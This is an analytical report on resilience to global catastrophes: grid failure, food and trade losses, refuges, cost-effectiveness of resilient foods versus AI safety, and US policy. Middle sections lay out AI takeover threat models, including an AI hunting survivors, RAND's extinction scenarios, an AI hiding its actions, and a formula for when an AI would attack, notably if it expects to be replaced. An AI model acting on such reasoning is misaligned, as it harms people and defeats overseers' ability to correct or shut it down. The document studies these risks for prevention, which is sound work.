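Crop yields fall by up to 75% in parts of Central Europe. In later years, wheat and maize yields fall by 48%, soybeans by 42% and rice by 35%. For comparison, *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) found that worldwide falls in crop production of more than 5% were rare between 1961 and 2023.

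These estimates of the losses are probably too low. Farmers who now get by without tractors have suitable seed, trained animals and a lifetime's practice, and the model in effect assumes that a farmer in Iowa has them too. It also leaves out the shortage of seed. An earlier study estimated the fall at 60%.

Still, the harvest might be enough. A 48% loss would leave 2,860 of today's 5,500 kilocalories of crops per person per day, and a 60% loss would leave 2,200, just above the 2,100 that people need. Everyone could eat enough only if hardly any food spoiled and none went to animals or biofuel. Transporting the food would be harder. Moersdorf's team reserves the world's diesel for tractors and leaves petrol for transport, but most heavy lorries also run on diesel. After a year of normal farm use, only about a quarter of the diesel stock would remain for them.

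Jehn and colleagues used the losses from the later years to model trade. Most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their food imports, compared with 50% to 100% after a nuclear war that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Wheat imports would typically fall by 20% to 30%, and by 40% to 60% in some African and European countries. Russia would overtake the United States and Canada as a wheat exporter because its farms use less fertiliser. If a war also destroyed industry, many countries would lose 70% to 100% of their imports.

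The trade model cuts exports by the same percentage as the harvest, which is optimistic. Suppose a country exports half of its crop and loses 30% of its harvest. If it feeds its own people first, its exports fall by 60%. The model also leaves out export bans and the loss of fuel for ships. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that these could make an infrastructure failure worse than a loss of sunlight.

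### What would keep people alive

Safe water is the most urgent need and one of the cheapest to prepare for. Towns can fit hand pumps or solar pumps to wells and keep generators at the main pumping stations. A litre of household bleach disinfects about 10,000 litres of clear water, a year's drinking water for nine people, though bleach weakens within months.

Farmers could replace some factory fertiliser with beans, manure and human waste. Each person excretes roughly 4 kilograms of nitrogen a year, so the world's population produces about 27% as much nitrogen as farmers now apply as fertiliser. Most of this waste is in cities, and farmers would have to compost it to kill germs. They would also need seed they can save from year to year, which rules out most commercial maize.

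For ploughing, Moersdorf's team assumes one animal for every five hectares, which would require about 300 million of the world's 1.4 billion cattle. There are enough animals, but few are trained to pull a plough, and villages in rich countries have hardly any harnesses or ploughs. Blacksmiths and farmers would have time to make some while the first year's diesel lasted, if they knew to start at once.

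Radio can replace some of the lost communications. After Hurricane Maria, 22 amateur radio operators went to Puerto Rico to help the Red Cross pass messages. Short-wave radios can reach hundreds of kilometres without any network and can run on a car battery. Putting a radio in every waterworks, hospital and grain store would cost little, but staff would need to practise using it.

Restoring the grid is harder. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers begin with a few that don't, often hydroelectric dams, and reconnect the rest in stages. Spain and Portugal did this on 28 April 2025, with help from France and Morocco, and had most of their power back by the next morning. The batteries that run switches and control-room telephones may last only hours, so a plan that takes a week to organise could fail. Spare transformers would help after a solar storm or an electromagnetic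 pulse. Companies share some spares, but they plan for losing a few units, not hundreds. The US Energy Department's five-year Project Armor pays for security upgrades at critical energy sites, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026).

Jehn's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history* recommends that governments add a continent-wide blackout to their national risk assessments and fund trials of foods that need no fertiliser. Some of the resilient foods proposed for a nuclear winter would be no use in a blackout, because producing them takes factories and power.

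### Would resilience make a shutdown affordable?

Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation would make leaders more willing to switch off data centres, networks or even electricity to stop an AI system, because they would expect people to survive the shutdown. He considers food the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe.

The table applies the expected-deaths rule for shutdowns to different death tolls. It shows how certain leaders would have to be that the threat was real if 8 billion lives were at stake and the shutdown had a chance r of working.

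| Deaths from the shutdown | Certainty needed if r is 50% | Certainty needed if r is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 100 million | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 50% | Never worthwhile |

Preparation that cut the deaths from 2 billion to 100 million could therefore make a shutdown defensible. It would also make a false alarm more dangerous, since leaders would need less evidence to order a shutdown.

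Experience suggests that fear of what could happen without a shutdown can matter more than the disruption a shutdown causes. In November 2018 the Californian utility PG&E considered cutting power in high winds but decided against it. One of its lines then started a fire that killed 85 people. In October 2019 it cut off roughly 2 million people to prevent another fire. Its customers were poorly prepared, and many complained bitterly. PG&E later made its shut-offs smaller and supplied more backup power, so preparation may matter more for keeping such a policy going than for starting it.

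The preparation needed depends on what leaders switch off. Shutting down data centres would be the least disruptive option, and their owners could do it without interrupting anyone's water supply. Shops, banks and hospitals that rely on cloud computing would need paper records, cash and a way to order goods by telephone. Cutting networks would be more disruptive, but governments have done it, as when Egypt's shut down nearly all of the country's internet for five days in 2011. Shutting down the power grid would be the worst choice in most cases, because large data centres have generators that can run for a day or more, while nearby homes would lose power immediately.

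No single person could order all of these shutdowns. A company can close its own data centres, but the United States has about 3,000 electric utilities, and most governments have no clear legal power to shut down AI systems. Grid operators already know how to black out whole districts to save a failing grid, so cutting the power is easier than deciding who may order it.

Gruetzemacher concedes that no country could handle an AI system running in many countries without either cooperating with other states or violating their sovereignty, but he doesn't work out how governments would cooperate. Suppose 20 countries host the system, each has an independent 90% chance of joining a shutdown, and the shutdown works only if all of them join. The chance of success is 0.9^20, or 12%, the lower value in the table. If better preparation raised each country's chance of joining to 97%, the chance of success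 would rise to 54%. The model is crude, since a partial shutdown might still help and governments would watch what others did. But it gives rich countries a reason to pay for food stores and backup power in poorer countries that host data centres, because one government too frightened to join could make everyone else's shutdown useless.

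## Whether anyone could survive an AI that wanted people gone

Governments can order an AI shutdown only while people are still able to switch the systems off. After that, people's survival depends largely on whether anyone, human or machine, is trying to kill the survivors. The catastrophes AI might cause fall into four cases, which call for different defences.

| Case | Example | What could help | When it fails |
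|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause a disaster | Terrorists design a pathogen with an AI system's help | Respirators, refuges, closed islands, food stores | The attackers can hunt down survivors |
| AI harms people as a side effect | Automated factories poison the environment | Sealed refuges and factory-made food, while people stop the cause | The damage never ends |
| AI seeks out survivors | An AI system kills people so that they can't interfere with it | Hidden refuges, perhaps | Nobody is able to stop the system |
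| People live on without control | Companies and governments hand over more and more decisions | Keeping the ability to manage without AI | People can no longer take the decisions back |

### Disasters in which nobody hunts survivors

When people use AI to cause a disaster, protective measures work as they would without AI. A respirator filters an engineered virus equally well whether or not AI helped design it. Human attackers would also find it hard to kill everyone, because an epidemic they started could kill their own pilots and suppliers before they reached the last isolated groups. But if they had AI systems that could hunt survivors for them, people in a refuge would face much the same danger as from an AI acting on its own goals.

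An AI system could also kill people without having any aim that concerns them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention an environmental change that leaves people with too few healthy children to replace themselves. If pollution from automated factories made each generation half the size of the last, 8 billion people would take about 21 generations, or nearly 600 years, to shrink to 5,000. A refuge with clean air and water could protect some parents, but with centuries to act, finding and closing the factories would be better. If the pollution ruined harvests within a year, stored food and resilient foods would matter much more.

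Remoteness would not protect people from an AI system that tried to reach everyone in order to help them and killed them by mistake. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count such accidents as agency risks. For example, an AI system ordered to vaccinate everyone on Earth would make a special effort to find isolated peoples. If the vaccine proved fatal years later, only those who had been able to refuse it would survive.

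### The case that nothing would help

Beckstead writes that hostile forces such as a runaway AI "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He gives no further argument, but a hostile agent is especially dangerous because it can plan ahead. An AI system could study a refuge's entrances, air supply and crew changes before attacking it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would die even if the AI did not hate them. They expect an AI far more capable than humans to have goals that nobody chose. More energy and materials, including those that people need to live, could help it pursue almost any goal. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* applies similar reasoning to people in remote places. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, and antibodies can limit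 a pandemic, but a technological civilisation run by AI could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system.

Heat from such growth could threaten even people whom the AI had ignored. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. By a rough calculation, if machines on Earth released another 12,000 terawatts of heat, for example from nuclear fusion, the planet would warm by about 6 °C, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour would add to that. Energy use would reach this level in a little over 200 years if it grew by 3% a year, and in about 25 years if it grew by 30%.

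An indifferent AI might still leave remote groups alone for a long time. It would have reason to act against people who could switch it off or build a rival, but a few hundred islanders without electricity could do neither. Their long-term survival would depend on how far the AI expanded. If it only needed to keep some data centres running, or built most of its industry in space, it might never make the islands uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion therefore depends on the AI having goals that it could always pursue further with more resources, and nobody knows how likely that is.

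Time is a bigger problem for survivors if the AI is searching for them. If 8,000 groups of a hundred people survived, and the AI found and killed 1% of the groups each year, about 2,900 would be left after a century and probably none after a thousand years. The groups could multiply, but the AI could also get better at finding them.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a team that tried to work out in detail how an AI could kill everyone. He published the results with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that the team set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would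 try, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

This method favours the sceptical answer, because an uncertain scenario does not refute the hypothesis. But it usefully forces the researchers to explain how the last people would die. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, which is too few to strike everyone or to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most fuel to burn, they would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. This fits the estimate that more than a billion people could still eat two years after a US–Russia nuclear war.

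Pathogens were harder to dismiss, and RAND could not rule out that they would cause extinction. According to Scientific American, the team thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, since the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. Isolation therefore matters most in this scenario.

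RAND's third scenario involved greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide, some of which last for thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this a true extinction threat that could disprove the team's hypothesis. The report also says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

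Releasing 500 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the strongest greenhouse gases, may not be enough to kill everyone. By standard estimates, it would warm the planet by about 8 °C. That would be a catastrophe, but people could probably still live near the poles. Extinction would take a larger release or stronger feedbacks than those estimates include.

The gas would also be hard to hide. Monitoring stations routinely measure sulphur hexafluoride, which makes up about 12 parts per trillion of the air. A leak of a thousandth of a 500-million-tonne stockpile would add about 19 parts per trillion. Prevention is much more promising than refuges here, because the heat could outlast any store of food.

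Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need in any of these scenarios:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people.

He thinks an AI's attempt would fail if it lacked any one of these four, but that someone might build an AI with all of them, perhaps by accident.

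Survivors would have their best chance if the AI still needed people to keep it running. If an epidemic killed the people who run power stations, an AI without capable robots would soon lose its electricity. People with a year's food could outlast it without fighting it. But an AI that understood this would wait until it had the robots, or keep enough workers alive to maintain its machines.

The four requirements may be harder or easier to meet than the separate scenarios suggest. An AI could combine several weapons, as the RAND team acknowledges a capable attacker probably would. In their example, quoted by The Sociable, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the remaining population centres. Researchers who studied each method alone could find survivors every time and still miss a combination that left none.

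### Taking control without killing everyone

Critics replied that an AI could take over without killing more than a small fraction of humanity. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the army surrendered within a day. The critics argued that after a takeover, an AI could cause extinction over any length of time and by any method, including ordering some people to kill others. They also saw no reason why an AI more intelligent than the researchers would use only the three methods the researchers had examined.

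The critics are right about control, which makes the size of the human population much less reassuring. If 800,000 people survived but an AI controlled every place they could live, their lives would depend on what it did next. RAND examined whether an AI could exterminate people who were still free to isolate themselves, which is the hardest version of the task for the AI.

The Dutch comparison is less convincing, because Germany already had an army in the country to enforce the surrender. An AI would need soldiers, police or machines of its own, so Vermeer's second and third requirements would still apply. The critics think an AI could hire or deceive people to do this work. That is plausible for a small attack, but ruling the world would require the cooperation of a great many people, or enough robots to replace them.

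The argument from unlimited time also assumes that the AI stays in control. People it had failed to conquer might disable it, another AI system might defeat it, or its own machinery might break down. No study of this kind can rule out unknown methods of killing, because researchers can never show that they have thought of everything. RAND's findings are therefore weak evidence of safety, but this limitation is not evidence that such methods exist.

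### When a refuge could buy time

A refuge can protect people from an AI that is searching for them only if it outlasts the AI's control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful than Beckstead about this. They suggest that measures designed to work after infrastructure and social order have broken down, such as Jebari's permanently staffed refuges, may increase resilience against agency risks.

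Suppose an AI has a small, constant chance *h* of finding a refuge each year, and people elsewhere have a small, constant chance *r* of disabling the AI. The chance that they succeed before it finds the refuge is roughly

*r* / (*r* + *h*)

If *h* is 10% and *r* is 5%, the refuge has about a one-in-three chance. With more refuges, the chance that at least one lasts long enough is higher:

| Refuges | *r* = 5%, found independently | *r* = 5%, all found together | *r* = 0 |
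|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 54% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 33% | 0% |

Building more refuges doesn't help if the AI can find them all with a single method, such as detecting their waste heat, and no number of refuges is enough if nobody can stop the AI.

A refuge for this purpose would therefore need different supplies from one for rebuilding farms. Its residents might include engineers who know where the main data centres are and how to cut their power, with radios that do not depend on public networks. Each time they used the radios or tried to cut the power, they could reveal the refuge, which would raise *h*. People elsewhere would also need to be able to act, because a hundred people underground could hardly shut down machines on several continents.

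*Islands as refuges for surviving* argues that even a 1% better chance of survival is worth considering, because nobody yet has a useful idea of how dangerous unsafe AI is. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by AI before 2100. If refuges saved humanity in one in a hundred of those cases, they would reduce the risk by 0.0038 percentage points, or about one chance in 26,000, but even that benefit requires *r* to be above zero.

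### Whether resilience could deter an AI

Preparation might also prevent an attack by making it less likely to succeed. An AI that compares the likely results of its options would attack only if

*P* > (*W* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

where

- *P* is its chance of success;
- *V* is the value to it of a successful takeover;
- *F* is the value to it of a failed attempt;
- *W* is the value to it of carrying on without an attack.

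Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100 (*V*), a failed attack at 0 (*F*) and not attacking at 60 (*W*). It attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%, so measures that cut that chance from 70% to 50% would deter it. But if the AI expects its developers to replace it with a system that has different goals, *W* might be only 5, and a 50% chance would be more than enough for it to attack. Deterrence therefore depends on how an AI expects to be treated as well as on people's defences.

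Some measures would deter much better than others. A secret bunker for a hundred people makes complete extermination harder, but it hardly affects a takeover. Manual controls, offline communications and enough food to survive a long shutdown would make a takeover harder, because they let governments fight back by switching off networks or data centres. A defence can deter an AI only if the AI knows about it. Governments could announce what defences they have but hide where they are, as they do with missile submarines.

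Deterrence might only postpone an attack. If an AI expected its chance of success to rise from 50% to 90% within ten years, it could wait. The delay would help if people used it to find out what the AI was trying to do, but not much if they gave the AI more control in the meantime.

There is no direct evidence that this kind of deterrence would work. The language models in Payne's simulated crises seldom backed down after nuclear threats. Those simulations are weak evidence of how a more capable system would weigh its own destruction, but they are a reason not to assume that an AI would be cautious.

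### Recovery while the AI still exists

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the path to an existential catastrophe into steps and ask for separate evidence for each one. The paper, a preprint dated 8 October 2026, offers a way to organise the argument. It contains no experiments and no estimate of the probability of extinction, so it should carry less weight than a study with data, but it helps to show what each side has left out.

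The paper treats the failure of "preservation or recovery" as a separate step between a worldwide catastrophe and a permanent one. This is close to the resilience layer of the three-layer model. Sienicki and Sienicki add that preservation can happen during the catastrophe, and that controlling AI and recovering from a failure of control may require the same institutions and infrastructure. For example, a cyberattack on the power grid could disable both a country's water supply and its government's monitoring of AI.

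In the dispute over RAND's study, Vermeer's team looked at whether some people would stay alive, while their critics looked at whether people would stay in control. Neither worked out how survivors might regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery need not restore today's institutions or technology, and after an AI takeover, trying to restore them might be dangerous. If parts of the AI survived on stored computers, as in Gruetzemacher's scenario, people who rebuilt the old networks could restart it. A refuge would therefore need clean equipment and a way to check any machine its residents found outside.

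### When everyone survives and nobody is in charge

An AI catastrophe could happen without killing anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as humanity losing its influence over its long-term future, with no realistic way to regain it. People might remain healthy and even rich. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how this could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

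One argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Governments in rich countries now raise about half of their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions. If most of that money came from AI companies instead, ministers could neglect citizens' health and education with much less damage to their budgets. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because their rulers can pay for an army and a civil service without taxing many people.

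Each step might look sensible to the person taking it. A company that replaced its managers with AI could undercut one that kept them, and a ministry could write rules faster by letting AI draft them. Changes in one area would also speed up changes in the others. For example, companies run by AI could spend their profits on lobbying and media to win laws that gave AI systems more to do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could count on governments to correct the economy, or on culture to correct governments. People might eventually die if they could no longer afford land and energy that AI-run companies also wanted.

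But people who delegate decisions to an AI system may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. Pensioners, for example, have stopped working but keep a great deal of power because they vote and own property. They live, however, in societies where other people run the courts, the police and the army. The danger is greatest if AI systems take over those jobs as well, because no human official could then refuse an order.

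People who moved into a refuge would only give up whatever influence they still had. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people have over important institutions, and societies to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's. These proposals are still general, and a company or country that adopted them on its own might lose business to rivals that did not.

Some preparations for a blackout would help, however, because people could do without AI systems for a while if waterworks staff could open valves by hand, hospitals had paper records and towns had stored food. If people came to depend on AI so heavily that a shutdown would kill a large part of the population, leaders would still have the legal right to switch the systems off, but under the expected-deaths rule they could hardly ever justify doing so.

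## What the measures cost and how their value is estimated

Stored food, refuges and manual controls cost money that could go towards preventing a catastrophe instead. Analysts compare such choices by estimating how much harm each dollar averts:

harm averted per dollar = P × L × m × T / C

where

- P is the chance of the catastrophe in any one year;
- L is the harm it would do, in lives or as a share of humanity's future;
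- m is the share of that harm that the measure would remove;
- T is the number of years for which the measure stays effective;
- C is its cost.

L depends on the value placed on future people, which can outweigh everything else. Suppose a $400 million refuge for a hundred people has a one-in-100,000 chance of being the only thing that saves humanity from extinction. Counting only people now alive, it would save an expected 0.001 lives, at a cost of $400 billion per life. If a trillion people could live in the future and each counts equally, it would save an expected 10 million lives at $40 each.

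### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, asked whether preparing resilient foods does more for the long-term future than further research on AI safety. They measured effects on the future as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential, so they did not need to guess how many people will ever live. A nuclear war could reduce that potential through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a recovery with worse values. They gave most inputs as ranges and sampled 32,000 combinations from them.

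One version of the model takes its estimates of harm and benefit from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other relies on the judgement of Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper.

| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale US–Russia nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's potential lost in that war | 42% | 7% |
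| Share of the loss that research and planning would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the averages gives a saving of about 1.5% of humanity's potential in the survey version and 0.5% in Sandberg's. The survey version adds another 2.3% for smaller shocks that cut world harvests by about a tenth, because the respondents thought even these would reduce humanity's potential by 13%. Sandberg put that loss at 0.03%, so the smaller shocks add almost nothing to his total.

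The AI half of the model puts the chance that AI permanently ruins humanity's prospects within a century at about 5%. It assumes that about 500 researchers will work on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would remove 3% of the risk. Each career costs $6 million and draws other people into the field. On these averages, $80 million would pay for 13 careers and save about 0.014% of humanity's potential.

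The full simulation compared resilient foods with AI safety at three levels of spending. Each cell shows the ratio of their average cost-effectiveness, then the probability that resilient foods are more cost-effective.

| Spending on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times, 98% | 100 times, 99% |
| Average over the first $100 million | 20 times, 92% | 10 times, 97% |
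| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times, 84% | 4 times, 93% |

The next dollar does best because the model assumes that each doubling of total spending brings the same benefit, and donors had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods by 2022. The ratios are lower than the average inputs suggest, probably because in a few of the simulation's draws the AI safety field is so close to zero in size that one more researcher looks enormously valuable. The probabilities are less sensitive to these extreme draws.

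The survey is the weakest part. Only 8 of the 32 researchers replied, including four people affiliated with ALLFED and two of the paper's authors. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours resilient foods. They also found that AI safety came out ahead only when they set three inputs to the pessimistic end of their ranges in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's. This is evidence that the result is robust only if the ranges are wide enough to include the true values.

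AI could also shorten T. The paper notes that advanced AI might make food preparations obsolete, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If that happened in five years instead of twenty, the 1.5% saving would fall to about 0.4%.

### Grilo's criticism of nuclear extinction estimates

Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for ALLFED, thinks such ranges are very far off. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, he puts the yearly chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at about one in 170 billion. The superforecasters' median works out at about one in 100,000.

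He multiplies a 1.3% yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.2% chance that the world then produces too few calories, and a one-in-a-million chance that this shortage ends humanity. This gives a yearly extinction risk of about one in 1.8 billion. He then combines it with a lower figure from the record of past wars, about one in 16 trillion, which depends on how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, he argues that power laws overestimate how often the largest events happen, because real frequencies usually drop faster beyond some size.

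The one-in-a-million figure comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter objected that this is how long species last in ordinary conditions, whereas the model's input should be the chance of extinction during a famine. Grilo replied that humans are so much safer than other mammals that only a famine would put them in a similar position. That reply is a guess about how likely humans are to go extinct in a famine, which is the point in dispute.

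Grilo also combines the two figures with a geometric mean, which pulls the result towards the smaller one. A plain average would be 47 times as high. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the risk is above 0.001% must put the overall risk at 0.0001% or more. Grilo accepted the principle but still expected his estimate to stay astronomically low. The commenter is right that a chain of small numbers can't justify so much confidence. Before 2008, for example, banks' models gave almost no chance to mortgage losses that then happened.

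The table shows the nuclear part of the food estimate recalculated with four different figures for the yearly loss. Every row uses the assumption that $80 million prevents 30% of the loss for 20 years. The last column compares the loss prevented with the 0.014% prevented by spending the same sum on AI safety.

| Whose estimate | Expected yearly loss of humanity's potential | Saved by resilient foods | Compared with AI safety |
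|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.25% | 1.5% | 110 times as much |
| Sandberg | 0.035% | 0.2% | 15 times as much |
| Superforecasters, extinction only | 0.00095% | 0.006% | 0.4 times as much |
| Grilo, extinction only | 0.0000000006% | 0.000000004% | One four-millionth |

The figure in the top row is about 400 million times the one in the bottom row. Grilo also thinks the risk from AI is much lower than in the model, at about 0.001% a year. If that rate held for a century, AI safety would still save about 70,000 times as much as resilient foods.

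Much of the gap arises because the survey asked about every way a war could damage the future, while Grilo estimates only extinction. One commenter who agrees with him about direct extinction thinks the indirect routes matter far more. A war that ruined Russia and the NATO countries could leave a dictatorship in control of advanced AI, or release a hidden arsenal of biological weapons. If such effects destroyed just 0.1% of humanity's potential, a 0.6% yearly chance of war would mean an expected loss of 0.0006% a year, a million times Grilo's figure. But food supplies would do little to prevent a dictatorship, so m would also be smaller for that kind of harm.

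Future wars may also be worse than present ones. A comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* suggests that AI and robotics could make warheads much cheaper, and that drone swarms might kill survivors in bunkers.

### Saving lives now or preventing extinction

Food measures can save living people at very low cost, even if Grilo is right about extinction. In the earlier illustration of nuclear famine, the expected number of deaths averted over ten years was between 100,000 and 100 million. If $80 million of preparation achieved about 30% of that benefit, it would cost about $3 to $2,700 per life saved. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.20 to $400 per life for smaller food shocks, and $900 to $7,000 for global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. These figures leave out the cost of producing the food after the disaster.

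Grilo would rather spend the money on keeping food trade going than on new food industries. He estimates that the yearly chance of a nuclear war leaving the world short of calories is only about 0.06%, so he expects distribution to be the problem in most nuclear wars.

Respirators also make more sense as protection for living people. A US stockpile might cost $500 million to buy and $80 million a year to maintain, or $1.3 billion over ten years. The superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8%, which implies about 34,000 expected American deaths per decade. If the masks prevented a quarter of them, each life saved would cost about $150,000. Using the biorisk experts' estimate of 3%, it would cost about $40,000. Either would be good value for the US government, whose agencies value preventing a death at more than $13 million, but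 poor value for a donor who could save a life abroad for a few thousand dollars.

Horn has estimated that an "ultimate bunker" would cost $200 million to $20 billion, including about 20 years of operation. If a $400 million refuge halved the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, which is a generous assumption, it would cut the chance of extinction over 20 years by about 0.0013 percentage points on the superforecasters' figures and 0.13 on the biorisk experts' figures. In the Denkenberger model, the same sum spent on AI safety would save about 0.07% of humanity's potential. The refuge would therefore be about fifty times worse than AI safety spending on the superforecasters' figures and nearly twice as good on the biorisk experts' figures. If the refuge cost $20 billion, it would be worse on both.

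### Would protection make people careless?

People who are protected from a disaster may take less care to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard. This is most worrying with private bunkers, because some buyers have unusual influence over governments and companies. If they expect to escape, they may push less hard for safety, and everyone else would bear the consequences.

One reply is that a bunker is a poor escape, because its owner would lose their business, their doctors and most of the people they know. American and Soviet leaders had shelters during the Cold War and still negotiated limits on their weapons, though this does not prove that the shelters had no effect. Nobody has measured how owning a bunker changes political behaviour. A technology executive who wrongly believed that a bunker would protect them from a hostile AI could take risks that were bad even for themselves.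 Public refuges would avoid much of the problem if trained crews occupied them and nobody could buy a place.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated how much moral hazard would reduce the benefit of food preparation. The prediction of nuclear winter in the 1980s raised the expected death toll of a nuclear war about tenfold, and Mikhail Gorbachev said it was one reason for cutting Soviet weapons. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which might have reduced the damage from a war by 10%. They infer that a tenfold change in the expected toll has only a small effect on arsenals, and that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of food preparation. They use 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's.

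This is one historical case, and the Soviet Union was also running out of money. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate. If preparation removed 30% of the harm from a nuclear war, it would do more good than harm unless it made war at least 43% more likely.

### Money taken from prevention

Preventing a war is better than surviving one, but this is a weak reason for governments to spend nothing on resilience. The United States alone budgeted about $2 billion for nuclear non-proliferation in 2021, and $80 million for food research would be 4% of that. The work also needs different people, since an engineer who turns straw into fuel can help turn it into sugar but has no special skill in arms control.

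The objection is stronger for small foundations, which do choose between the two. Grilo cites estimates by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research that a pilot study of a resilient food would be 14 times as cost-effective at improving health as GiveWell's top charities, and that lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals would be 5,250 times as cost-effective. Even after he discounts the lobbying figure by 99%, it is about 50 times, still well above the figure for the pilot study.

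A low-cost measure can be the best use of the next dollar even if most of the money should go elsewhere. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparing for a loss of industry would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. They still concluded that AI safety matters more overall and should receive more money in total.

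### Who pays

The US Congress tried once to make the government responsible for the whole problem, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess global catastrophic and existential risks every ten years. The U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent loss of control to AI in which people survived would not count as existential.

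The Act also requires a plan for meeting civilians' basic needs. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely inoperable, and that the armed forces can't give much help. These assumptions are unusually severe for a government plan. FEMA must then test the plan in an exercise. But the Act gives the department no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, and it sets aside no money for food, masks or shelters.

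The first assessment was due in December 2023. RAND carried it out and announced it at the end of October 2024 in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). It covers six threats: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. The law requiring it had support from both parties (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*, 2024). The next assessment is due in 2033.

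It isn't publicly clear whether FEMA has written the civilian plan or held the exercise. In May 2026 a council appointed by President Trump proposed replacing the agency with a leaner body and leaving more of the work to the states (CBS News, 2026, *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*). Relying more on the states would suit an ordinary hurricane better than the catastrophe in the Act, in which the states can barely function. By September the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, but states still did not know what federal help to expect (Brown, 2026, *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*).

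Philanthropists have paid for much of the research, in small amounts. Grilo counts $15.3 million in grants for reducing nuclear risk from grantmakers aligned with effective altruism, much of it for work on nuclear winter. The Centre for Effective Altruism funded the comparison of resilient foods with AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that donors could pay for food preparations now if governments agreed to repay them out of the savings should a catastrophe come. A government willing to sign that agreement could instead pay the $80 million itself.
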